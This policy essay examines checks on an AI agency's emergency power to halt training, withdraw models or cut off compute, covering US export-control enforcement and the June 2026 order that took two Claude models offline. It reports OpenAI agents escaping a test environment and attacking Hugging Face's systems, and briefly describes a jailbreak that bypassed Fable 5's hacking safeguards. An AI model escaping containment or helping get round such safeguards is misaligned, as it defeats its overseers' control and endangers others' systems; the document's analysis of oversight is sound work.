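# Who oversees an AI enforcement agency with emergency powers over computing hardware and deployment

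## The emergency powers at issue and the ways to check them

An AI enforcement agency is a public body that can order a company to stop building, offering or running an AI system, and can punish the company if it refuses. Its strongest power is the halt order, which binds a company to stop a training run, withdraw a model or give up hardware. Regulators mostly work more slowly, by writing standards, collecting reports and fining firms afterwards. An emergency order takes effect immediately, usually before the company can respond and sometimes before anyone outside the government has seen the evidence.

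Powers of this kind exist today only in part. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty AI laws, codes and company policies across the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements to stop a system in only seven. Even so, in June 2026 a US export-control order led the developer Anthropic to take two of its Claude models offline for all users worldwide (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). A month later, two members of Congress introduced a bill to create a federal shutdown power (DW, 2026, *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models*).

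### What an agency could order

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. Developers build one in a training run, which takes weeks or months of calculation on many specialised chips, and an agency could order them to stop partway. This is probably the easiest order to reverse, because a developer that later won permission could resume from a saved copy of the partly trained model. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) notes that developers commonly save such copies, called "checkpoints", to see how the training is going. The developer would still have lost weeks of training, which matters a good deal if its competitors kept going.

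An agency could also order a company to withdraw a model after deployment, which is when the company makes a trained model available to users inside or outside the company. A company that keeps the model on servers it controls and sells access over the internet can shut off that access within hours and restore it about as quickly. The consequences may be harder to reverse, depending on what people were using the model for. Anderljung and colleagues advised against building services on a frontier model where a sudden withdrawal would itself be dangerous. The order fails altogether once the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the trained system, are circulating publicly, because anyone with suitable hardware can then run a copy. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that running a model takes much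 less computing power than training one.

Stopping an AI system is more complicated when it is an agent, which acts through software tools as well as producing text. Perez lists six places where someone could interrupt a running agent: the model itself, its connections to outside tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the chips, and the power supply. Different firms often control them. An agent that loses one tool may look for another, and interrupting it at any of the six places doesn't undo the messages it has sent, the payments it has completed or the records it has altered.

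An agency's bluntest order would be to cut off compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. It could tell a cloud company to stop serving a developer, have the electricity cut, or seize the machines. Sastry and colleagues explained why a state can control chips much more easily than data or algorithms. Large AI sites are easy to detect. Chips are physical objects, so officials can count them and deny people access to them. Very few companies design and manufacture them, and some steps in the supply chain depend on a single company. They estimated that AI chips for data centres made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022, so an agency could in principle control them and leave ordinary computing alone.

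Ownership has become more concentrated since then. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost entirely on such firms for their computing. The data centers are also hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site first. That site could draw about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026, compared with an average of about 800 for the city of San Diego.

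So a handful of orders could halt a frontier developer's work. They could also disrupt many bystanders, since Epoch AI points out that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers, and a data centre may be running other customers' work when it is shut down. Epoch AI puts the typical capital cost of a data centre at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing equipment. If that equipment has a useful life of five years, each idle month wastes about $500 million per gigawatt, and returning control of the hardware to its owner does not recover that money.

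An agency would also need legal authority to use these powers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum from around 2024, reviewed the US statutes that might apply to chips, training or release. One was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law under which the president could in theory direct scarce chips to companies that meet licensing conditions. No president had used that allocation power since the end of the Cold War. The memorandum concluded that a complete system of oversight would need new legislation.

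### Why proponents want the order first and the hearing later

Administrative agencies commonly issue orders that take effect before a court reviews them, and Perez finds such orders in almost every regulated field, from aviation and rail to environmental protection. One reason to extend them to AI is the size of the possible harm. Sastry and colleagues wanted governments to reserve compute controls for harms so large that nobody could pay for them afterwards, and they thought catastrophic and national-security risks were often of this kind. Another reason is that court review takes time. Model weights can leak during litigation, and no later order can retrieve them. Attackers might also learn about a weakness from a public hearing before anyone has fixed it.

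Advocates can now point to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The office of Ted Lieu, a sponsor of the shutdown bill, complained in *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026) that the models had roamed the internet unchecked for four days. But on Perez's account, Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and stopped it without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents only four days later. During those days, even an agency with full legal authority would probably not have known whom to order. A faster legal procedure would not have shortened the delay, which came from the time needed to identify the source.

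The features that make the power quick also make it easy to misuse. An official who does not have to show evidence before acting can act on weak evidence or a grudge. By the time a judge reviews the order, the company's customers may have gone elsewhere. A company that knows its product could be shut down overnight also has a strong reason to agree to informal requests, which may leave a court nothing to review. OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model in June 2026 because the administration asked it to. Perez reports that the company complied under protest and that the government's leverage rested on voluntary agreements.

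### Wrongful halts and missed halts

A wrongful halt is a halt order that the facts or the law did not justify, and a missed halt is a justified order that the agency issued too late or never issued. Perez illustrates both errors with the stop button on an escalator. An escalator that stops for no reason can injure the people standing on it. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before an employee stopped the machine, and he died ten days later.

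When an agency becomes more willing to stop models that might be dangerous, it also stops more safe ones. Suppose it thinks a model is dangerous with probability p. Let M be the harm from leaving a dangerous model running, and W the harm from stopping a safe one. Stopping the model has the lower expected harm when pM is greater than (1 − p)W, that is, when p exceeds W/(W + M). If leaving a dangerous model running would be 99 times as harmful as stopping a safe one, the agency should act once the probability of danger passes one per cent. Of every hundred orders it issues right at that threshold, about ninety-nine will stop a safe model.

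An overseer cannot tell from the number of mistaken orders whether the agency is being prudent or abusing its powers, because either could produce a long run of them. Officials can also excuse an order too easily, since if they claim a large enough harm M, almost any probability p will justify it.

A check that makes orders harder to issue raises the agency's threshold for acting, so it shuts down fewer safe models but leaves more dangerous ones running. The main way to reduce both kinds of error is better information about which models are dangerous, but the agency needs to have testers and access to models in place before the emergency.

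The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms, is poor evidence of whether missed halts or wrongful halts are more common. Perez had two language models classify some 1,400 of its entries, and roughly 80% of the 1,213 that remained after exclusions involved no stop at all. But people file an incident when an AI system has hurt someone, so a model that an agency wrongly withdrew would seldom appear there. The database would therefore show mostly missed halts even if wrongful ones were frequent.

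The oil industry offers better evidence than AI of the harm done by stopping too much. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010, the US Interior Department banned deepwater drilling for six months, and a federal court blocked the ban because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. Perez recounts that rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, permits fell sharply, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. The spill itself presumably accounts for some of that.

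### Capture in both directions

Officials can make either error honestly, but regulatory capture gives them a motive to make it. A captured agency serves some or all of the firms it regulates instead of the public. It may favor an established firm by failing to halt a model it ought to stop, or by halting a rival's model on grounds it would never apply to the established firm.

Regulatory capture usually starts with a gap in expertise. Anderljung and colleagues observed that an agency short of skilled staff knows less than the firms it oversees and becomes easier to capture. The gap is wide for frontier models because the developers design the tests and interpret the results. An agency that cut off a developer's compute might also have to work through that developer's competitor. Google, for example, holds around a quarter of the compute counted in Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*,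 trains its own frontier models and rents capacity to outside customers.

Favouritism is harder to detect when the agency spares an incumbent than when it punishes a rival, because a decision not to act often leaves no document and nobody with a reason to complain. Even a punished rival may struggle to prove favouritism from its own file, since the proof depends on how the agency treated comparable models. In a June 2026 essay quoted by Rozenshtein, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that government should be able to block models that present unacceptable risks, but with "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

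In 2023, when these worries were still hypothetical, Anderljung and colleagues argued for government oversight and possibly licences, but conceded that the power to constrain frontier models had "real potential for abuse at the hand of narrow political interests". They left open who should hold that power and which institutional checks should limit it. They also feared that licensing would concentrate power in the companies that held licences. To guard against regulatory capture, they suggested cooling-off periods before former officials work for regulated firms, rotation of posts inside the agency, and the use of independent experts.

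A year later, Sastry and colleagues warned that powerful actors, including corporations, might try to use state control of compute for their own ends, and that remote off-switches could create a security vulnerability. The safeguards they listed included inspectors general, judicial review, advisory boards and public reports. Both papers had contributors from OpenAI, and the 2023 paper also had contributors from Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so some of the people describing the danger of capture worked for companies that might attempt it. Both papers left the practical design to later work.

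### The checks and when they act

A legislature can restrain a halt power by requiring several approvals before an order goes out, for example from the agency's head, a second department and a panel of technical experts. This protects the company and its users from one official's mistake or malice. It also delays halts and can give each approver a veto, so a captured approver could block a needed halt by doing nothing. The requirement adds little protection if all the approvers owe their jobs to the same politician.

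Once an order is in force, the company can ask the agency to reconsider it. Reconsideration can take only days, since the reviewers already have the secret material. It protects the company against factual mistakes, such as an order about a flaw that engineers have already fixed. It is weak protection against bad faith, because the reviewers may be the people who made the decision.

In judicial review, a court outside the agency examines whether the order was lawful, and it may grant a stay, which suspends the order during the challenge. US judges often apply the arbitrary-and-capricious standard, asking whether the agency gave a reasoned basis for its decision rather than whether they agree with it. If the evidence is secret, the court may hold an *ex parte* hearing, at which it hears only the government. Granting a stay in every case would protect companies best, but it would defeat the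 purpose of an emergency power.

Courts mainly protect whoever receives the order. They do little when the agency fails to order a halt when it should, because the company it spared will not sue. A win in court also may not last. After the court blocked the 2010 drilling ban, the Interior Department withdrew it and issued a second one with the same effect, and an appeals court held that the injunction had covered only the first.

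An inspector general is an official inside government who audits and investigates an agency and reports to its head and to the legislature. Inspectors have access to internal files, so they can examine why the agency failed to act as well as why it acted. This makes them one of the few checks that protect the public when the agency fails to order a needed halt or quietly favours an incumbent. They usually arrive after the event and normally cannot lift an order. They also need removal protection, a legal rule that usually allows an official to be dismissed only for stated causes. Without it, the government can dismiss inspectors whose findings embarrass it.

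Reports to the legislature come later still, often once a year. They protect the public's control over how officials use the power. Legislators who notice that every order has applied to the same company can hold hearings, cut the agency's budget or rewrite the law. These steps take too long to help a company that an order has just taken offline.

With automatic expiry, an emergency order lapses on a fixed date unless the agency renews it. Nobody has to sue or investigate, which protects small firms and users who can't afford a lawsuit. Perez would require each order to state its reasons, set out the conditions for resuming, and expire after a short period unless the agency shows again that it is necessary. But the danger may outlast the deadline, and the agency can start renewing orders out of habit.

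Compensation comes last, when the government pays for the losses that a wrongful halt caused. It protects the company's owners, and its customers if the law covers them, without delaying the order. But an idle gigawatt of computing capacity costs something like $500 million a month, and having to pay that could deter an agency from acting at all. If the treasury pays instead, the agency has less reason to be careful.

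## How US export-control enforcement is checked

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the branch of the Commerce Department that decides who abroad may receive advanced American chips, is the closest US agency to an enforcer of limits on compute. It can cut off a company's supply overnight. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives the bureau most of its powers, also bars most of the court challenges that other US agencies face. So the bureau is a fair test of what happens when the job of checking a fast-acting power over computing hardware falls mainly to colleagues, auditors and politicians.

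### The bureau's tools

Most of the bureau's work is licensing. Its rules set out which goods need a licence for which countries, and it consults the Defense, State and Energy departments on applications. If they disagree, an interagency committee takes up the case. The committee's chair, who comes from Commerce, normally decides, and the other departments can appeal as far as the president. For emerging technology, the act allows the committee to decide by majority vote instead (U.S. Code, *Title 50—War and National Defense*).

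The Entity List names foreign parties to which American firms generally cannot ship. An interagency committee can add a company if it has reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that the company is acting against US national security or foreign policy. The committee adds companies by majority vote but can remove them only by unanimous vote, so a single department can keep a company on the list.

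The bureau's closest equivalent to a halt order is a temporary denial order, which bars a person or company, American or foreign, from taking part in US exports. Enforcement staff request the order from an assistant secretary without telling the target. They must show that it is needed to prevent an "imminent" violation, but under the regulation (eCFR, *Temporary denials*), imminent can mean either soon or likely. The bureau must publish the order with its reasons, and the order lasts at most 180 days.

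The target can appeal at any time to an administrative law judge, an official who hears disputes for agencies, but the appeal does not suspend the order. The judge normally reviews written submissions and has ten working days to recommend a decision. The under secretary who runs the bureau then has five more working days to accept, change or reject the recommendation. A company can therefore get a final decision about three weeks after it appeals. But the under secretary is the superior of the official who signed the order, and needs only "reason to believe" that the order is required to uphold it.

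The 180-day limit is also less strict than it looks. The Bureau of Industry and Security can seek any number of renewals, each for another 180 days, or for up to a year if it alleges a pattern of violations. It first issued such an order against the Iranian airline Mahan Airways in March 2008 and was still renewing it in 2024. The bureau cited continuing violations in that renewal, so the order's duration doesn't prove abuse. But it does suggest that an expiry date does little to restrain an agency that decides for itself whether to renew.

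The bureau's least visible tool is the is-informed letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular product, customer or country. Lawfare explained that the requirement takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that usually precede a rule. The company can apply for the licence, but the same bureau handles the application. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the government does not publish these letters, and they often precede public restrictions. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that the chip designer Nvidia received such letters about sales to China in 2025. S&P Global (2026) reported that after the bureau used one on two AI models in June 2026, its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that no interagency review had been necessary. The bureau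 can therefore send a letter to an American developer without the vote it needs to list a foreign company.

The bureau works with the Justice Department against chip smuggling. Its agents can seize goods, but the government must then follow the ordinary federal forfeiture procedures, which let an owner contest the loss in court. Judges have more say over these seizures than over an order that ends a company's export business. In December 2025, prosecutors in Texas announced the seizure of more than $50 million in Nvidia equipment and cash from a smuggling network.

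### What the 2018 act removes

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the general law on how US agencies act, requires them to publish proposed rules and consider comments. It also lets people harmed by an agency's decision ask a court to set it aside, usually under the arbitrary-and-capricious standard. One sentence of the 2018 act exempts most export-control functions from both the rulemaking requirements and this court review. Civil penalties still require notice and a hearing on the record, so a company has more procedural protection against a fine than against a letter that closes its largest market.

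Congress had made the same exemption in the Export Administration Act of 1979. The National Academies observed that this was the only major export-control statute with one. But according to the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review*, the 1979 act also stated Congress's intent that new controls go out for public comment where practicable. The matching section of the 2018 act has no such statement. It does require the president to notify one Senate and one House committee before changing the regulations, but this duty does not seem to cover a private letter.

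Repealing the exemption would not restore every ordinary procedure, because the Administrative Procedure Act separately exempts "foreign affairs" functions from public comment. In March 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio declared that these functions include controlling goods and technology at the border. Lawyers quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Notice Removing Trade From APA Review Ultimately Subject to Court Review* (2025) expected the courts to decide for themselves how much the exception covers.

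Companies can still bring two kinds of claim despite the 2018 act. A company can argue that the government violated the Constitution, for example by taking its property without due process. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a case under a different national-security law, the federal appeals court in Washington held that a Chinese-owned company was entitled to see and answer the unclassified evidence against it. An American AI developer would presumably have at least as strong a claim. A company can also argue that the agency acted *ultra vires*, meaning beyond the powers Congress gave it.

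### Changji Esquel and Xiaomi

In July 2020 the Commerce Department put Changji Esquel, a company with a spinning mill in Xinjiang, on the Entity List, accusing it of using the forced labour of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. The company disputed this and sued, arguing that the listing was *ultra vires*, or beyond the department's legal authority. Its argument from the text of the act was respectable. Under the act, the secretary must list foreign persons who are a threat under a policy covering weapons, terrorism, hostile military programmes and attacks on critical infrastructure. Protecting human rights appears only in a separate subsection.

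In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022), the D.C. Circuit rejected a company's argument that the Commerce Department had no power to list it over human rights. The Export Control Reform Act lets the commerce secretary take any other action necessary to carry out the act, and nothing in it plainly forbade such a listing. The company had to show that the department had broken a "clear and mandatory" limit, and the judges gave the government extra deference because the case concerned foreign policy. They compared the claim to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate long throw in American football. The Supreme Court used the same comparison in 2025 in a dispute over nuclear waste.

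The opinion's treatment of facts is more worrying for an AI developer. Changji also argued that the department had never given the specific facts that its own regulation requires. The judges doubted that breaking a regulation could count as acting *ultra vires*. Even if it could, they said, this kind of review did not call for them to assess the department's evidence or explanation. On that reasoning, an agency with the power to restrict dangerous models could be wrong about whether a model was dangerous, and the developer could not win on that ground. The ruling came two years after the listing and settled only whether to suspend it during the lawsuit. At the end of August 2021, the month after the lawsuit began, Changji's parent group said that negotiations with the department had not produced a resolution, according to Just Style's *Esquel workers globally pay price for US shoddy enforcement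 action*.

Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker, did far better in court against the Defense Department. In January 2021 the department named it a "Communist Chinese military company" under a 1999 defence law, which would have barred Americans from investing in it. Decisions under that law were still subject to the Administrative Procedure Act, so Judge Rudolph Contreras could examine the department's reasons. The department had relied largely on the company's investment in 5G and AI and on a state award to its founder. Contreras found these reasons inadequate and blocked the designation on 12 March, eight weeks after the department announced it. The department withdrew it in May.

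Companies do lose under this kind of review. The drone maker DJI failed to get off a successor list in September 2025, even though the judge rejected some of the Defense Department's grounds. The government may have had unusually little evidence against Xiaomi, but nobody outside the government could establish whether it had any more against Changji.

### Auditors, committees and the Megaspeed case

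The remaining checks come from Congress and the auditors. The bureau must report to Congress every year on its enforcement actions, its licensing times and the licences it has approved for restricted buyers. Outside reviewers have mostly complained about the bureau's limited capacity. In December 2024 the majority staff of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that the bureau, with a budget of about $191 million, relied too heavily on chip companies to police themselves. The same month, the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, published a review of the advanced-chip rules, focusing on how the bureau wrote them and helped companies comply.

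Some of the pressure for a stronger bureau comes from industry. In March 2025 Anthropic asked the administration to give the bureau more money, according to Export Compliance Daily's *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls* (2025). Anthropic may well be right that the bureau needs it, but the company also competes with Chinese developers who want the same chips.

The clearest public allegation that the bureau failed to call a halt over AI hardware concerns its handling of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and Nvidia partner. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 because it suspected that Nvidia chips were being diverted to China. It asked Nvidia for records in May 2025 and inspected a site in Singapore that June, according to the official chronology in EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Megaspeed says it complies with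 the law.

According to a New York Times report summarised in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026), Nvidia's general counsel emailed the agents investigating Megaspeed in August 2025 and said Kessler had given Nvidia permission to contact them. The agents declined to meet and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them to keep handling the case by the book. The Justice Department later asked Commerce to pause its work and took over the case as a criminal inquiry.

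That sequence doesn't show that Nvidia got the investigation stopped. A criminal inquiry is unlikely to benefit Nvidia, and the Justice Department's public statement alleged no wrongdoing by Nvidia or Commerce officials. But Commerce could in principle have restricted Megaspeed during the criminal inquiry. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Commerce had been late to do so. President Trump then suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed to protect relations with China, according to Newsday's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). As of 1 December the Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) listed no public charges.

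As with most missed halts, no court was likely to correct the delay, because the 2018 act closes the usual route to court for anyone who might have complained. Most of the scrutiny came from press reports. AsiaOne's *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* (2026) reported that House Democrats then demanded records by 1 December. That was fifteen months after the email, and members of the minority party cannot issue subpoenas. The department's inspector general could read the correspondence without anyone's permission.

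### Licences for a share of the revenue

Nvidia's dealings over its own licences were more open. In April 2025 the government stopped sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to fit earlier export limits. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied Trump in person, and three months later the administration reversed its decision (Becher 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from licensed chip sales to China. Trump said he had first asked for 20%.

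Lawyers objected that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and that the 2018 act forbids charging a fee for processing or considering a licence application. Both objections look serious to me, but an unlawful deal can survive as long as both parties want it, because a US court will hear a challenge only from a plaintiff who has suffered an injury of its own. The obvious plaintiff is the exporter who pays, but Nvidia and AMD wanted the licences. A taxpayer would almost certainly lack standing, and a competitor would have to show that the deal had harmed it.

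In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for a 25% cut of the sales. Prosecutors announced the Texas seizures the same day, in a case about smuggling chips that included the H200. This time the administration arranged to collect its share as a tariff when the chips, made in Taiwan, entered the United States for testing. The payment is therefore formally a tax on imports, which the Constitution allows.

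The bureau changed its licensing policy to match in January 2026. It now reviews such exports case by case, after previously presuming in effect that it would refuse them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Applicants must show that the sale won't reduce supply to American customers, that the buyer has screening procedures, and that the chips have been independently tested in the United States. Kessler had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

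The public learned the scale of the approvals only in November 2026, when Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the 2018 act to publish licensing records that normally stay confidential. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), the requests covered 3.4 million chips. The bureau had approved 879,868 of them, about a quarter, though some of the rest may have been awaiting a decision. The approved buyers included Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, all on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. Some buyers joined that list only after the bureau had cleared their licences, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), so not every approval went against a warning that was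 already public.

Far fewer chips seem to have arrived. The records, dated 11 May, mark the transactions "Approved, not shipped". In July, Kessler told Congress that H200 exports to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. By November, Nvidia was saying it had stopped shipping H200s to China, according to EconoTimes.

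On 16 November 2026 the bureau issued a rule aimed at Chinese firms that rent American chips in overseas data centres. Suppliers now need a licence if a data centre could give these firms substantial computing capacity, and chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil face new licence requirements. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes it as an interim final rule, which can take effect before the public has commented. The House has also passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and a Senate proposal would let Congress review licences for advanced chips going to China.

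Huang had resigned a few days before the rule came out, after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. So the government loosened its chip controls after he lobbied the president and tightened them after he left. Company influence could explain this sequence, but Trump's shifting aims in trade talks with China could explain it about as well. Outsiders have little chance of telling which explanation is right while the bureau rarely has to defend its reasons in court.

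### Does the bureau need this much freedom?

The case for wide discretion rests on secrecy, speed and expertise. A listing may depend on an intercepted message or an informant, and disclosing the evidence could make the source unusable. Chips are small for their value, so a buyer who learns that a restriction is coming can stockpile them or move them to another shell company within days, while a lawsuit takes months. Judges know less than officials about foreign military programmes, and the Changji panel cited a long custom of deferring to the executive on such matters.

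These are good reasons to let the order come before judicial review, but much weaker reasons to stop a judge from examining the evidence afterwards. A court can examine classified material *ex parte*, without the other side present, and the order can stay in force while it does so. Secrecy also cannot justify shielding from review a revenue share that the president announced himself. The bureau already had nearly all the freedom its defenders ask for when it investigated Megaspeed, so if it acted too late, judges were not the cause.

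## The June 2026 order that took two Claude models offline

Before June 2026 the Commerce Department had mostly used is-informed letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. On 12 June it sent one to Anthropic about two Claude models, one of which had been open to the public for three days. Anthropic switched both off worldwide that night. The controls lasted eighteen days, and most of what outsiders know about them comes from leaks, Anthropic's statements and questions in Congress.

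### From launch to shutdown

Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already strained when the models came out. In April Anthropic had introduced Mythos, a model that could find unknown flaws in software and exploit them without human help. The company thought it too dangerous for general release, so it gave it only to selected organisations, which used it to repair their own systems in a programme called Glasswing. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the administration approved a list of 111 further organisations, many of them foreign, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about fifty more. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecoms company, of ties to China. The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before the June launch.

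On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both used the same underlying model, but Fable had much stronger safeguards. These included classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block hacking requests. Anthropic had deliberately set them to block many harmless requests as well. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a person close to the company who said that Anthropic had notified the government of the launch several times and that nobody had objected.

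Researchers at Amazon soon found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with White House officials about another subject. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Two people familiar with Amazon gave this account to Herrera and Nolan. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

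Accounts conflict on how much warning Anthropic received on Friday. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early in the day trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 pm and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without describing the threat. By that account, the deadline passed nearly three hours before the formal order arrived. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* instead counts the 90 minutes from the order, but Herrera and Nolan also place the deadline before the order.

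The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The restriction also applied inside the United States, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees, because export rules can treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner there as a "deemed export" to that person's country. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and by about 10 pm it had disabled both models for everyone.

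### The government's case and Anthropic's

Much of the government's case rested on Anthropic's own warnings. The company had said that Mythos was too good at hacking for public release, and Fable used the same underlying model, with only safeguards to restrict it. If people could get round them, Anthropic had in effect released what it had promised to hold back. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House, gave the administration's account on X the next day. He said it had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and had acted "reluctantly" after he refused, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*.

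Officials may have had other evidence. Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but could not say what the suspicion was based on. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations with the company (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*).

Anthropic gave its side on the night of the shutdown in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said officials had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. It said the flaws Fable found were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It also said no tester had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide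 range of hacking abilities. Applying the government's standard to everyone, the company said, would stop all new frontier releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute.

Anthropic's later account added that in one case Fable had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. The company said every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models.

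If that is right, removing Fable did little to hinder attackers, who could have got the same help elsewhere. But an official might reasonably have worried more about what a determined attacker could do with the same method than about the handful of flaws in Amazon's report. Amazon's researchers had been working on Fable for only a few days. Anthropic answered that testers had spent thousands of hours before the launch looking for something broader and had not found it.

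Most security specialists who spoke publicly sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report at the company's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders normally ask. More than eighty cybersecurity executives signed an open letter against the controls. According to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*, they did not dispute that these models could find flaws and write working exploits, but argued that other models could too. In AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls*, one group that helped draft the letter accepted that states may regulate their technology companies, but said that no developer could meet a standard of perfect resistance to jailbreaks.

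Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who briefly served in the Trump administration, said he could not tell whether the order was a legal attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. The administration was already fighting the company over Pentagon contracts, which gave people a reason to suspect an attack. Sacks denied that the order was connected to that dispute.

The published evidence suggests that the halt was wrongful, or at least much broader than the reported defect. Moussouris had seen Amazon's report but not any intelligence the government held, and most of the other signatories had probably seen neither. The jailbreak alone makes it hard to explain why the order also covered Mythos 5, which was available only to vetted partners and had fewer safeguards to bypass. The earlier quarrel over foreign access to Mythos could be the reason, though no official has said so.

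### Amazon and the other callers

It would have been odd for Amazon to try to use the government against Anthropic as a competitor. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, and its cloud service sells access to Claude, so a long shutdown would have cost it money. People familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy had stressed his concern about every frontier model, including those from other developers. Politico's source said the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of Fable, which would make the company less of an instigator.

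Axios did not name the other callers or say what they told officials, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them competed with Anthropic. A competitor has an obvious motive to report a dangerous flaw, but it may also have the skill to find one. An agency that ignored competitors' warnings would miss real dangers. It can guard against manipulation by recording who called and running the same test on other companies' models, including the caller's.

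It is unclear whether Commerce did anything like this. At a House budget hearing in July, Kessler said that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether the Bureau of Industry and Security had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body elsewhere in Commerce, S&P Global reported. The letter came only about a day after Jassy's call to Bessent. That is very little time to evaluate a new jailbreak, although government testers already had some experience with Fable's safeguards from working on them in the weeks before its launch.

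An official also told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because they had not reached Mythos's level. This reason for treating Anthropic differently is hard to reconcile with the evidence about the jailbreak, since weaker models could apparently do everything described in Amazon's report.

### How the controls came off

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday and met Commerce officials on Monday 15 June. By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse, according to Herrera and Nolan. According to press accounts, officials wanted guardrails nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts consider impossible with current methods. On Thursday Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal that included a joint method for judging how serious future jailbreaks were.

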